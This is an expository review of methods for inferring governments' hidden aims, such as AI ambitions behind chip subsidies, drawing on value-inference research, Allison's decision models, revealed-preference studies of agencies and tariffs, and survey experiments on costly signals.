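Less absurd explanations cause more trouble in practice. Suppose a government puts a chip factory in a poor region with few engineers. An observer who thinks the government is competent may conclude that it wanted jobs. Another who thinks it is incompetent may conclude that it wanted chips for AI and chose a bad site. They could agree on every fact about the factory and still disagree about the aim. People often share assumptions about what is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Analysts in different countries may therefore draw different conclusions from the same factory.

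### How much modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions would let observers infer the rest from enough data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated actors moving around small grids, where some squares were worth reaching and others worth avoiding. Some actors planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and half of them also made random errors. A program had to infer from their behaviour which squares they valued.

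The researchers then measured what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred values. The table gives averages over all simulated actors.

| What the program assumed about the actor | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its competence | 3% |
| It never makes mistakes | 67% |
| It makes random mistakes, but fewer when they are costly | 80% |
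| It is close to rational, with its actual biases learned from the data | 86% |
| Its biases can be learned from other tasks where its goals are known | 90% |

A rough assumption of competence therefore made a very large difference, but too strong an assumption could still fail badly. When the program modeled an actor as never making mistakes and the actor made random ones, the share fell to about 9 percent.

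These results are encouraging in principle, but governments are much harder cases. The program had 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the actors planned the same way in all of them, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Nobody has 8,000 comparable decisions by one government. The last row of the table still suggests a practical method. An observer could study programmes whose purpose nobody disputes, learn how often the ministry running them chose poor sites or underestimated costs, and allow for these habits when judging the chip programme.

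### Governments without a single aim

The argument so far treats the government as one actor. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares foreign policy to a chess game in which a viewer can see the pieces move but not who moves them. The viewer will assume that one player is trying to win, even though several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by routine, or several players with different goals might be bargaining over every move.

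Allison turned these possibilities into three models of how governments act. In the rational policy model, a nation chooses the best means to its goals, so an analyst infers the goal by asking what the action would best achieve. In the organisational process model, actions come from large organisations following established procedures. In the bureaucratic politics model, they come from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power.

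Soviet spending on missile defence in the 1960s shows how much the choice of model matters. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on the system while its relations with the United States seemed to be improving, and American observers wondered what objective could explain both. The combination is puzzling only if one actor chose both policies. On the organisational model, Allison suggests, the Soviet air-defence organisation had its own priorities and enough money to keep deploying the system. On the political model, decisions about weapons were also part of a struggle for position among Soviet leaders, since moving resources changed who held power.

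Allison also argues that organisations continue programmes well after the costs exceed the benefits, and that their budgets usually change only a little from year to year. A government's tenth annual payment for a computing centre may therefore show little except that it also paid the year before. The organisations that spend the money also have their own aims. The US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first budget because it reduced the Air Force's share of defence spending, even though it raised the Air Force's funding by about 4 percent.

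By Allison's account of the politics, the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 resulted partly from shared caution, partly from who trusted whom, and partly from a mistake, although it looks like a carefully chosen middle course between doing nothing and attacking. Kennedy at first wanted an air strike limited to the Soviet missiles. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara feared nuclear war, and the president's brother Robert objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. The Air Force also said it could not guarantee that a limited strike would succeed, partly because it had classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later found that moving them would take six days, and put the limited strike back among the options.

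Even the position of the ships may have been misleading. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader Khrushchev more time to decide. Allison infers from the time and place of one boarding that the Navy had kept to its original line, though he admits that his reconstruction is partly speculative. If he is right, the ships' positions reflected the Navy's plan, and a Soviet analyst would have been wrong to treat them as a sign of Kennedy's intentions.

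Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that the assumptions of Allison's models are often unclear and that the organisational and political models overlap. They suggest asking four separate questions: how many people decide, whether they share goals, how rational they are, and how much they know. Separating these questions helps avoid the common mistake of inferring disagreement from a muddled policy, since officials who share a goal may still fail to coordinate. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book still did not explain the crisis or resolve some of the conceptual problems. These criticisms weaken Allison's models as theories, but an observer still has to show that a single decision-maker chose an action before inferring a single aim from it.

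### A majority without a majority reason

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill to subsidise chip factories needs 51 votes to pass. Eighty members vote for it and 20 against. The supporters have four different reasons, and the last column shows how many votes the bill would have received if everyone with the reason in that row had opposed it.

| Reason for supporting the bill | Members | Votes without them |
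|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 30 | 50 |
| Supply security | 25 | 55 |
| An edge over a rival | 20 | 60 |
| Preparation for advanced AI | 5 | 75 |

No single reason was shared by a majority, even among the bill's supporters. The members who wanted jobs were the only group that could have defeated the bill by changing sides, yet 50 of its 80 supporters had some other reason. It would be wrong to say that the legislature passed the bill either to create jobs or to prepare for AI.

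Five members had the aim the observer is looking for, but the bill would have passed 75 to 25 even if they had voted against it. Its passage was therefore almost equally likely with or without anyone who wanted to prepare for AI, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. If 26 of the other supporters had opposed the bill, it would have passed 54 to 46, and the five could have defeated it by switching sides, so their importance depends on how everyone else votes as well as on what they want.

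Counting votes also leaves out who wrote the bill. The five may have drafted it and added the benefits that attracted everyone else. The bill would then exist because of preparation for AI, even though it passed because of jobs and supply security. An official statement of purpose may not help, because, as Allison observes, leaders often keep their reasons vague so that people with different reasons can agree.

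Groups can also fail the consistency test when none of their members would. Suppose one legislator ranks factories first, ports second and tax cuts third. Another ranks ports first, tax cuts second and factories third, and a third ranks tax cuts first, factories second and ports third. By two votes to one, they will choose factories over ports, ports over tax cuts, and tax cuts over factories. An observer who saw this record might think that the government was irrational or that its aims had changed, even though no legislator's preferences had changed.

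### Choices that narrow the possibilities

Repeated choices help narrow down a government's aims if conditions change between them. If a government pays for a second factory under the same conditions as the first, every aim that explained the first payment also explains the second. If unemployment has almost disappeared by the second payment, jobs become a less likely reason for it. A change of governing party also helps, particularly if the new leaders have different voters to please but see the same intelligence reports.

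A government's choices reveal the most about its aims when different aims would lead to different choices. A government that wanted jobs would prefer a plant with many workers to a highly automated one. A government worried about shortages in the car industry would want the older chips that cars use, which are of little use for training AI. It is harder to tell whether a government wants an edge over a rival or is preparing for AI, because in either case it would favour advanced chips. The difference might show if the rival fell far behind, because a government that cared only about its lead could then spend less, while one that wanted AI for its own economy would have reason to keep spending.

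Comparing a government's choice with an option it refused can show how much value is left to explain. Suppose a company offers a plant with the same jobs and supply security for 5, and the government instead chooses one that costs 8. Something else about the more expensive plant must have been worth at least 3 to the government. That could be the ability to make AI chips or a minister's friendship with the owner. If the plants differed only in whether they could make AI chips, the choice would be much stronger evidence that the government wanted that ability.

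The people deciding must also have known about the refused option and believed it would work. Someone who knew only that Kennedy had rejected a limited air strike might conclude that he thought even a small attack was too dangerous. In Allison's account, Kennedy had wanted that strike but dropped it after hearing that it could not be done.

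## Statistical studies that estimate government aims from many decisions

Some parts of government make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, such as choosing routes for roads, banning or permitting chemicals, or setting tariffs on thousands of products. Economists use records of these decisions to estimate how much weight a government gives to each of several aims. The method works only if the options differ in how well they serve those aims. If some options offer more jobs and others cost less, an analyst with enough cases can work out the most extra money an agency will pay for a job.

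### Routes for California's freeways

McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a way to infer an organisation's decision rule from its choices. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied this method to the freeway routes chosen by the California Division of Highways. The division chose among distinct routes, so an analyst could compare the route it chose with those it rejected.

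Models of this kind give each route a score, for example:

score = a × travel time saved − b × cost + c × political support + everything else

The analyst assumes that the division picks the route with the highest score, treats "everything else" as random, and looks for the weights a, b and c that make the actual choices most probable. If the division usually pays an extra $3 million to save drivers a million hours but usually refuses to pay $5 million, it is acting as if an hour were worth between $3 and $5. McFadden used the method to test what form of cost-benefit calculation the division used, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced the routes.

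The random part allows for occasional odd choices by assuming that the agency makes mistakes, but fewer when the consequences are worse. This assumption worked fairly well in the simulations by Shah and colleagues.

McFadden claimed only that the organisation behaves as if it followed the rule. Engineers, politicians and residents may have fought over every route, in which case the weights describe how the fights usually ended. The weights may be enough to predict the next route, as long as the same groups keep fighting in the same way. But an observer could not tell from them what anyone in the division wanted.

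### The price of avoiding a cancer case

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save*, studied decisions by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about substances that cause cancer. They looked at 39 products containing asbestos, 245 uses of pesticides on particular food crops, and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. In their model, the EPA bans an asbestos product if

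a × cancer cases avoided − b × cost of the ban + other factors > 0

If we leave the other factors aside, the agency bans a product whenever the cost per case avoided is below a ÷ b, which is the most it will make society pay to avoid one case. Van Houtven and Cropper estimated a at 4.85 and b at 0.099 (with costs in millions of 1989 dollars), which gives a threshold of about $49 million, with a margin of error from $37 million to $61 million.

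The EPA had full figures for 31 of the products. A simple cut-off at $49 million per case correctly predicts the EPA's decision for 27 of them. Guessing, without cost data, that the EPA would ban every product would have been right for 21, so the cut-off improves on guessing, but by less than its 87 percent success rate suggests.

The threshold is high compared with the usual standard, the value of a statistical life. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent, on average, one death. Van Houtven and Cropper cite estimates of about the same size, based on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The EPA's asbestos decisions imply a value roughly ten times as high.

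The EPA's decisions can also be compared with the criteria in the laws it was applying. The laws on asbestos and pesticides required it to weigh costs against benefits, though Congress didn't specify how much cost a given benefit would justify. The Clean Air Act required it to set limits on toxic air pollutants that gave an "ample margin of safety", without considering costs.

| Decisions | Were costs supposed to count? | Implied value of avoiding one cancer case (1989 dollars) |
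|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Yes | $49 million |
| Pesticides, cases among workers applying them | Yes | $52 million |
| Air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | No | About $15 million |
| Air pollutants, after the ruling | Only once the risk was acceptable | About $200 million |

Before 1987 the EPA was less likely to choose an air pollution standard if it was expensive, even though the law did not allow it to consider cost. An analyst could have found this prohibited aim from the decisions alone. An environmental group sued the EPA over the practice, and a federal court provided independent confirmation by ruling that the agency had improperly considered costs. However, the aim was not well hidden, since the group knew enough about it to sue.

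The ruling changed what the EPA was allowed to count, so the jump to $200 million afterward does not mean that officials had come to value life more than ten times as highly. The implied value is the weight on cancer cases divided by the weight on cost, so it becomes very large as the weight on cost approaches zero. A version of the model that follows the court's reasoning fits better. It assumes that the EPA kept its old value of about $15 million where the person most exposed to the pollution faced a lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000, and ignored costs where the risk was higher. An analyst who did not know about the ruling might have mistaken this legal constraint for a change in the agency's aims.

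The pesticide decisions have a different problem. The value for workers is imprecise, with a standard error of about $30 million, and the value for people who ate the food is oddly low, never exceeding $100,000 per case. Van Houtven and Cropper suggest that regulators may not have believed their own agency's figures. One official estimate was that macadamia nuts sprayed with a single fungicide caused 200 cancer cases a year. That estimate assumed that residues stayed on the nuts at the legal maximum, but most of them disappear before anyone eats the nuts. If officials privately thought the true number was 2, they could have valued each case a hundred times as highly as the model implies and made the same decisions. So even with hundreds of decisions and the agency's published estimates, it is still hard to separate officials' beliefs from their values.

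### A model of tariffs and lobbying

Companies and workers who benefit from a tariff may pay politicians to introduce it. In 1994 the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published "Protection for Sale", a model of this exchange. Goldberg and Maggi (1999) used a slightly simpler version to estimate how much the US government cared about lobbies' money.

In the model, a country buys imports at fixed world prices. A tariff raises the price at home, which benefits the owners of the protected industry but costs the country as a whole more than they gain. Owners in some industries organise lobbies and offer the government contributions in return for favourable tariffs. Each lobby wants the highest welfare for its members after subtracting what it pays. The government chooses tariffs with this objective:

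β × general welfare + (1 − β) × contributions

If β is 1, the government cares only about general welfare. If it is 0, it cares only about contributions. Bargaining leads to the tariffs that are best for the government and the lobbies together, because any other tariffs would leave a gain that they could share. The result is the same as if the government gave extra weight to the welfare of lobby members. For an industry with tariff t, it is

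t ÷ (1 + t) = [(I − α) ÷ (β ÷ (1 − β) + α)] × (output ÷ imports) ÷ e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 otherwise, α is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby, and e measures how strongly imports fall when their price rises. An industry with a lobby gets a higher tariff if it produces a lot relative to imports, because its owners gain on everything they sell and the country loses less when there are few imports to discourage. It gets a lower tariff if e is large, because the tariff then does more damage. The formula gives a negative tariff for an industry without a lobby, because members of other lobbies are also consumers and want cheap imports.

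For example, consider an organised industry whose output equals imports, where e is 2 and a fifth of the population is in lobbies. If the government gives equal weight to welfare and contributions (β = 0.5), the tariff is 50 percent. If β is 0.98, the tariff is about 0.8 percent. An analyst who observes the tariff and knows everything else in the formula can solve for β.

### The surprising estimate

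Goldberg and Maggi studied 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They measured protection as the share of an industry's imports that faced any non-tariff barrier, such as a quota or anti-dumping duty. They didn't use tariffs because countries negotiate those with each other, whereas the model describes a government acting alone. They counted an industry as organised only if its campaign contributions exceeded a threshold, because every industry contributed something and a literal reading of the model would have made all of them organised.

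The pattern of protection broadly fitted the model. Among unorganised industries, those facing more imports relative to their output had more protection. Among organised ones, the relationship seemed to be reversed, as predicted, although the evidence was weak. But the estimate of β was about 0.98, with a margin of error of 0.01 either way. In an earlier version of the study, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) put the weight on general welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions, and called this "surprisingly high".

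The estimate was surprising because economists had adopted the model to explain how money influences trade policy, and it suggested that money had very little influence. Goldberg and Maggi could still reject the idea that the government cared only about welfare. They attributed the high estimate to the openness of the American economy, where barriers affected on average only 13 percent of an industry's imports. In the model, a government that sells protection but provides so little of it must care a great deal about the public. The American government might instead have kept barriers low because it feared retaliation, but the model leaves out that motive, so the estimate would count it as concern for general welfare.

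Another implausible estimate was that lobbies represented between 84 and 88 percent of the population. The data could not determine this share precisely, and in one version the margin of error ran from 41 percent to an impossible 126 percent. The measure of protection, the share of imports subject to barriers, was also crude. It was only 7 percent for cars, yet an earlier study had found that limits on Japanese cars were equivalent to a tariff of about 60 percent. Goldberg and Maggi tried doubling and tripling their measure, which hardly changed β, but even tripling it raises the figure for cars to only 21 percent, still far below 60.

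Imai, Katayama and Krishna raised a more basic objection. They simulated a government that imposes quotas when imports surge, but only for organised industries. When they analysed the simulated data as other economists had analysed the real data, they obtained estimates consistent with "Protection for Sale". The usual estimates therefore cannot show that a government weighs welfare against contributions as the model describes, because a much cruder rule could produce them too.

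### Who benefits from American tariffs

Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Trade Not Free*, avoid choosing a theory of politics in advance. They assume only that tariffs are efficient in a limited sense: given the policies available, no change in tariffs could make some Americans better off without making others worse off. Many models of voting and lobbying have this property. It follows that the tariff on any good equals

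− sum over people of (weight on the person × change in the person's relative income when imports of the good rise) + effect on world prices + correction of other problems, such as pollution

Suppose an extra dollar of imported shirts would cost garment workers 10 cents relative to everyone else, and an extra dollar of imported toys would cost toymakers the same. If the tariff is 16 percent on shirts and 4 percent on toys, and the goods are otherwise alike, the government is acting as if it cares more about garment workers than about toymakers.

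Adão and colleagues applied this formula to the 2017 US tariffs on 71,689 combinations of product and country of origin. Nobody can observe how each tariff affects everyone's income, so they estimated the effects with a model of the economy that had 22 sectors and 51 regions (the states and Washington, DC). They tested the model on the trade war that began in 2018 and found no significant difference between the changes in earnings it predicted and those that followed. But the margin of error around the observed changes was wide, so a much worse model could also have passed the test.

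The researchers found that the wish to favour some workers over others accounted for 31.6 percent of the variation in tariffs. Differences between sectors contributed 28.9 percentage points and differences between states 2.7. The most favoured sectors were clothing, vehicles and metals, which together employed 0.7 percent of workers. The tariffs implied that giving $1 to someone in these sectors was worth as much to the government as giving $2.38 to an American chosen at random. Among workers in sectors that trade internationally, the 5 percent who benefited most from this favouritism gained at least $1,700 a year, while the 10 percent who fared worst lost at least $624. Estimates of the weight the government gave to different workers remained similar in twelve alternative versions of the analysis.

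The researchers then asked which theory of politics could explain the weights. Workers in swing states, which can decide presidential elections, did not have significantly higher weights, but workers in the five sectors that spent heavily on trade lobbying did. Their income counted about 91 percent more than other people's. In Grossman and Helpman's model, this means the government valued general welfare only about 1.1 times as much as contributions. Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of 50 to 88 times would make lobby members' income count only 1 or 2 percent more.

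The two estimates of the same quantity therefore differ by a factor of at least 45. The studies use different years, trade barriers, measures of lobbying and models of how imports affect income, and it is not clear which difference matters most. Neither estimate is a safe guide to how far lobbies influence American trade policy. The evidence is better for the more modest claim that organised industries get more protection.

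*World Trading System For Whom* (Adão, Becko and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to tariffs around the world. On average, countries set tariffs as if a transfer to foreigners were worth 25 percent less than the same transfer to their own residents. Few governments would announce such a figure, and probably none has calculated it.

### Inferring aims from income taxes

Adão and colleagues took their basic idea from the inverse-optimum method in research on taxation. Economists using this method start with the actual taxes and work out how much each income group would have to matter for those taxes to be the best ones. Ordinarily, they start with a view of how much each group matters and work out the best taxes from that.

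For example, suppose a small rise in the top tax rate would cost high earners $100 million at their present incomes, but they would respond by working less or avoiding tax, so the treasury would collect only $60 million more. If the government has already chosen the best rate for its purposes, it must be indifferent to this change. It must therefore value $100 million held by high earners as much as $60 million of revenue, which means it gives each of their dollars a weight of 0.6.

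The result depends on how the government expects taxpayers to respond. If officials expected to lose only $20 million to these responses, they would be acting on a weight of 0.8. If the true loss were $110 million, the rise would reduce revenue, and an analyst using that figure would calculate a weight of −0.1. Taken literally, a negative weight means the government would give up revenue to make high earners poorer. More likely, the government misjudged how they would respond.

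A negative weight is therefore a warning that an assumption may be wrong. Adão and colleagues found none in their tariff study, which gave them some reassurance. However, a government can misjudge a policy's effects without producing a negative weight, so the analyst would get no warning.

### Aims that are not in the model

All these methods estimate weights for a list of aims that the analyst has drawn up in advance. If an aim is missing from the list, the decisions it influenced may look random, and the aim becomes part of "everything else". About two-thirds of the variation in American tariffs either looked random or came from motives that the researchers controlled for but did not study. A missing aim may instead favour the same options as a listed one, in which case analysts will attribute its influence to the listed aim. For instance, if the United States protected its metal industry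 partly to secure supplies in wartime, this would have appeared in the tariff study as a special concern for metalworkers.

Analysts can look for aims missing from a model by adding variables. Goldberg and Maggi tried unemployment, the number of jobs, union membership and several others. None significantly improved the model, though unemployment and the number of jobs came closest. This test could reveal only aims for which they had thought to collect data. An analyst can infer from a cluster of unexplained decisions that something is missing, but still has to guess what it is and find a way to measure it.

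Studying one kind of policy at a time can also hide an aim. Adão and colleagues give the example of a small country that can subsidise producers freely. It could favour some producers entirely through subsidies and set every tariff at zero. Someone looking only at the tariffs would conclude that it treated everyone equally. Similarly, an observer who studied only a government's grants to chipmakers might miss a preference pursued through military contracts.

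The studies also assume that governments know what their policies do. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that if policymakers' beliefs about the economy differ from everyone else's, nobody can identify their preferences without first specifying those beliefs. This problem is less serious for routine decisions, where officials can see the results of earlier ones and correct their mistakes. Van Houtven and Cropper could also use the EPA's own estimates of costs and cancer cases, which are a reasonable guide to what officials thought at the time, even if the estimates were wrong.

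### Rare decisions about a new technology

The asbestos decisions show how misleading a single case can be. The EPA banned asbestos in parts for automatic transmissions, at a cost of $500 million per cancer case avoided. It allowed asbestos packing, although a ban would have cost only $43 million per case. An observer who knew only about the first decision would conclude that the agency was willing to pay at least $500 million to avoid a case. One who knew only about the second would conclude that it was not willing to pay $43 million. The estimate of $49 million comes from considering all the products together. (The transmission ban involved very few cases and cost only $200,000 in total, so officials may not have given it much thought.)

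A government's subsidy for an exceptionally large chip factory may be the only decision of its kind that an observer can study. Routine decisions can help the observer interpret it because they show how often governments do unusual things for ordinary reasons. Suppose governments pay more than $1 million per job in 5 percent of ordinary factory subsidies, and a government with a hidden aim for AI would pay that much for a chip factory half the time. Such a payment is then 10 times as likely if the government has the hidden aim, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. An observer who initially gave the hidden aim a 5 percent chance should raise it to about 34 percent after seeing the payment.

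But ordinary factories may be the wrong comparison, because chip factories employ few people for their cost and governments have other reasons to want them. If governments without the hidden aim pay more than $1 million per job for 40 percent of chip factories, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the chance of a hidden aim rises only to about 6 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on which past decisions the observer considers similar, and for a new technology there may be too few of them to reach a conclusion.

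Researchers can also break one large decision into many small ones. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) did this in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* for California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum and which its designers could have arranged in many ways. They first estimated how strongly each area's support depended on its expected economic gains. Then they compared the planned network with alternative designs and concluded that the planners cared a great deal about winning political support.

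An observer could study a chip programme the same way, by comparing the sites, types of chip and contract terms that the government chose with those it turned down. The observer would have to include preparation for AI in the list of possible aims from the start, and would need some measure of how much officials thought each option would contribute to it. The EPA had a table of expected cancer cases for the asbestos products it reviewed. Officials deciding on a chip programme may have nothing comparable for AI, and may disagree about what the technology will be able to do.

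## Experiments on how people read costly actions

An observer trying to work out why a rival built a chip factory seldom has hundreds of similar decisions to compare it with, and usually has to judge from the cost of that one factory. Political scientists have studied such judgements by describing a foreign policy action to people and randomly varying its cost. Most of these experiments concern resolve, a state's willingness to carry out a threat, rather than what a state expects from a technology. They are still relevant to hidden aims, because in both cases people have to infer something they can't see from the cost of another state's action.

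### Threats that cost 0, 2 or 10

In December 2017 Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one of the four kinds of cost and an amount of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly".

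The survey explained each kind of cost in a sentence or two. With reducible costs, X had already paid but would get the full amount back if it carried out the threat. With tied hands, X would pay only if it did not carry out the threat. People then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
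|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with a free threat, a cost of 10 raised the rating by 0.85 for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands and 1.84 for reducible costs. Installment costs raised it by 0.35, which could be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount installment costs, as they do other future costs, and may also doubt whether the sender will keep paying.

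A cost of 2 mostly did not raise the average above that for a free threat. For three of the four kinds, the average was slightly lower, though these differences could also be due to chance. This is probably because people compared the cost X took on with what it could have taken on. They knew that the scale ran to 10, so a state that stopped at 2 had chosen not to go higher. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal may reveal that a state lacks the resolve for a larger one.

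Likelihood ratios can show why this would be a sensible way to read the signal. Suppose that 20 percent of resolved states pay nothing, 20 percent pay 2 and 60 percent pay 10, while 45 percent of bluffers pay nothing, 45 percent pay 2 and 10 percent pay 10. A resolved state is then six times as likely as a bluffer to pay 10, a likelihood ratio of 6. The ratio for paying 2 is 0.44, the same as for paying nothing, so a reader should treat a payment of 2 as mild evidence of a bluff.

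At the low level, only reducible costs raised the rating, from 3.11 to 4.04. Quek tentatively suggests that people expect a state to follow through when it can recover what it has spent, however little that is. But the comparison with tied hands casts some doubt on this. At the low cost of 2, either signal leaves X 2 worse off if Z stays and X backs down, and no worse off if X carries out the threat. People rated the two threats about equally at a cost of 2 (4.04 and 4.18) and at a cost of 10 (4.95 and 4.91).

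The two kinds of threat differed mainly when the cost was 0, where the reducible version scored 3.11 and the tied-hands version 4.45. X paid nothing in either, so the two descriptions meant the same thing. With at least 130 people in each group, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is larger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from 0 to 10. Perhaps people took the statement that X would get back "a value of 0" if it fought to mean that X had nothing to gain. Whatever the reason, the unusual persuasiveness of low reducible costs depends on how people read one oddly worded sentence. An observer should be cautious about using this result to argue that cheap preparations, such as a small stockpile of minerals, are especially convincing.

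To isolate the effect of cost, Quek left out everything a real observer would know about the two countries. In *Research*, a collection of summaries of published studies, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reports that he and four colleagues repeated several well-known survey experiments with different amounts of detail. Telling people that a situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference, but adding context weakened the effects of the factors being tested. The same costs would therefore probably have influenced people less if Quek's survey had named the countries and described their history.

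### Senders who paid and receivers who did not respond

In experiments that Quek published in 2016, people played both sides of a dispute for money, whereas nobody played Country X in that survey. Some took part over the internet and others in a laboratory at MIT. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, which gave them more reason to fight. A sender could make a threat that cost nothing or one that cost 2. In the game's only separating equilibrium, paying for the threat is a reliable sign of high resolve.

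Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Those with high resolve paid more often, so payment was evidence of resolve. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats worked on 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in the laboratory.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found a greater response to costly actions. They gave written scenarios to elite decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and to members of the public. Both tied hands and sunk costs made a state seem more resolved to both groups. But the leaders differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were associated with their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

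The results may conflict partly because the costs differed in size. Quek's players could pay only 2, and in the later survey a sunk cost of 2 also had no effect, while a cost of 10 had a clear effect. The receivers in Quek's game might have responded to a larger payment.

The results may also depend on what a costly signal is compared with. Quek notes that earlier experiments compared it with either a free signal or no signal at all. Comparing a costly threat with silence measures the combined effect of the threat and its cost. In the sunk-cost version of the 2017 survey, 54 percent of those who read about a free threat found it credible, so a costly threat could easily outperform silence even among people who ignored its cost.

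Players in a game also have to act, whereas people in a survey only give an opinion. Suppose a receiver will give way only if they think the chance of a fight is above 60 percent, and a payment raises their estimate from 40 to 55 percent. A survey would record a large effect, but in the game the receiver would stand firm with or without the payment. Because the studies differ in all these respects, nobody can tell from their results which difference matters most.

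Online surveys of ordinary people can provide some evidence about how officials judge foreign governments. Kertzer collected 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. In another comparison, elite decision-makers interpreted costly signals much as the American public did. However, officials at work also have secret reports, colleagues and more time.

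### Readers who disagree about the same cost

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement's supporters in the United States saw the limits as a real sacrifice, while many opponents thought Iran had given up little. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments on members of the American public to study how people interpreted such a signal.

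Signalling models usually assume that every observer sees an action's cost in the same way. Kertzer and colleagues found that people interpreted it through their existing beliefs, accepting information that fitted their general outlook and being sceptical of information that did not. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most, so the signal left Americans more divided.

Under Bayes's rule, the same concession can bring two readers' views closer together or push them further apart, depending on how costly each reader thinks it was. Suppose a trusting reader gives an 80 percent chance that a rival has peaceful aims, and a suspicious reader gives 20 percent. If both think the concession is four times as likely from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, their estimates rise to 94 and 50 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44. But if the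 suspicious reader thinks the concession cost almost nothing, and so is only 1.1 times as likely from a peaceful state, that estimate rises only to 22 percent. The trusting reader's estimate still rises to 94 percent, so the gap grows to about 73 points.

The suspicious reader in this example may be reasoning soundly, since someone who has studied the rival's past deceptions could have good grounds for a low ratio. Motivated reasoning occurs when people choose the ratio because it protects what they already believe. The two are hard to distinguish in a single judgement. One test is to ask people to write down, before they know what the rival has done, how much various concessions would change their minds. If a reader said beforehand that closing a facility would be strong evidence but dismisses the closure after it happens, they need to explain what has changed.

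The same problem arises with chip factories. An analyst who already suspects a government of seeking dominance through AI will tend to treat its talk of jobs as a cover story, while another will believe that jobs are the aim. After reading the same budget, the two can disagree more than they did before.

People may also read hostile and friendly actions differently. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim calls this a negativity bias.

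Some of this asymmetry could be reasonable. A state that plans to attack has a motive for making friendly gestures, whereas a peaceful state usually gains little by appearing hostile, unless it is bargaining. Troops who leave can also come back. However, an observer who applied the asymmetry without checking these conditions would make a growing error. Suppose that a rival takes five hostile steps and five friendly ones, and that each should count equally. Doubling the odds of hostility after each hostile step and halving them after each friendly one would leave the odds where they started, but an observer who ignored the friendly steps would multiply the odds by 32.

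The fault may be worse when each side believes that its own actions are obviously defensive. In a survey experiment in China and the United States, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found evidence of this pattern in both countries, especially among the Chinese participants. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective often led them to favour escalation. People who conclude that a rival is frightened may see it as harmless, or they may expect it to attack.

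### Groups and first impressions

Governments seldom leave these judgements to one person. In a large experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues tested whether groups correct their members' mistakes. They asked individuals and small groups to assess an adversary's resolve, then gave them new information and asked again. The groups started with significantly higher estimates than the individuals and changed them less. In a small group, the first impression may therefore matter more than any later signal, even a costly one.

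Neither half of this result proves that groups are less accurate. High initial estimates would be right if adversaries are usually resolved, and a group that had already considered the question well would have less reason to change its view. The combination is dangerous, though, because a committee that starts with an exaggerated estimate of a rival's ambition will need more evidence than an individual would to lower it.

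Three earlier group experiments, which Kertzer also summarises, suggest that a better committee structure is unlikely to solve the problem. Kertzer and colleagues studied biases that can make people more hawkish, such as the tendency to see other people's actions as deliberate. Groups with a leader and groups of equals both showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Diverse groups did no better than similar-minded ones and were slightly more likely to disagree. The tasks were about foreign policy in general, so the results do not show how a team of technology specialists would read a chip programme, but they are a reason not to assume that a judgement is sound because a committee reached it.

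### How sure national security officials are

The studies of resolve show how signals change people's beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are correct. Testing that requires questions with known answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and training schools in North America and Europe. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

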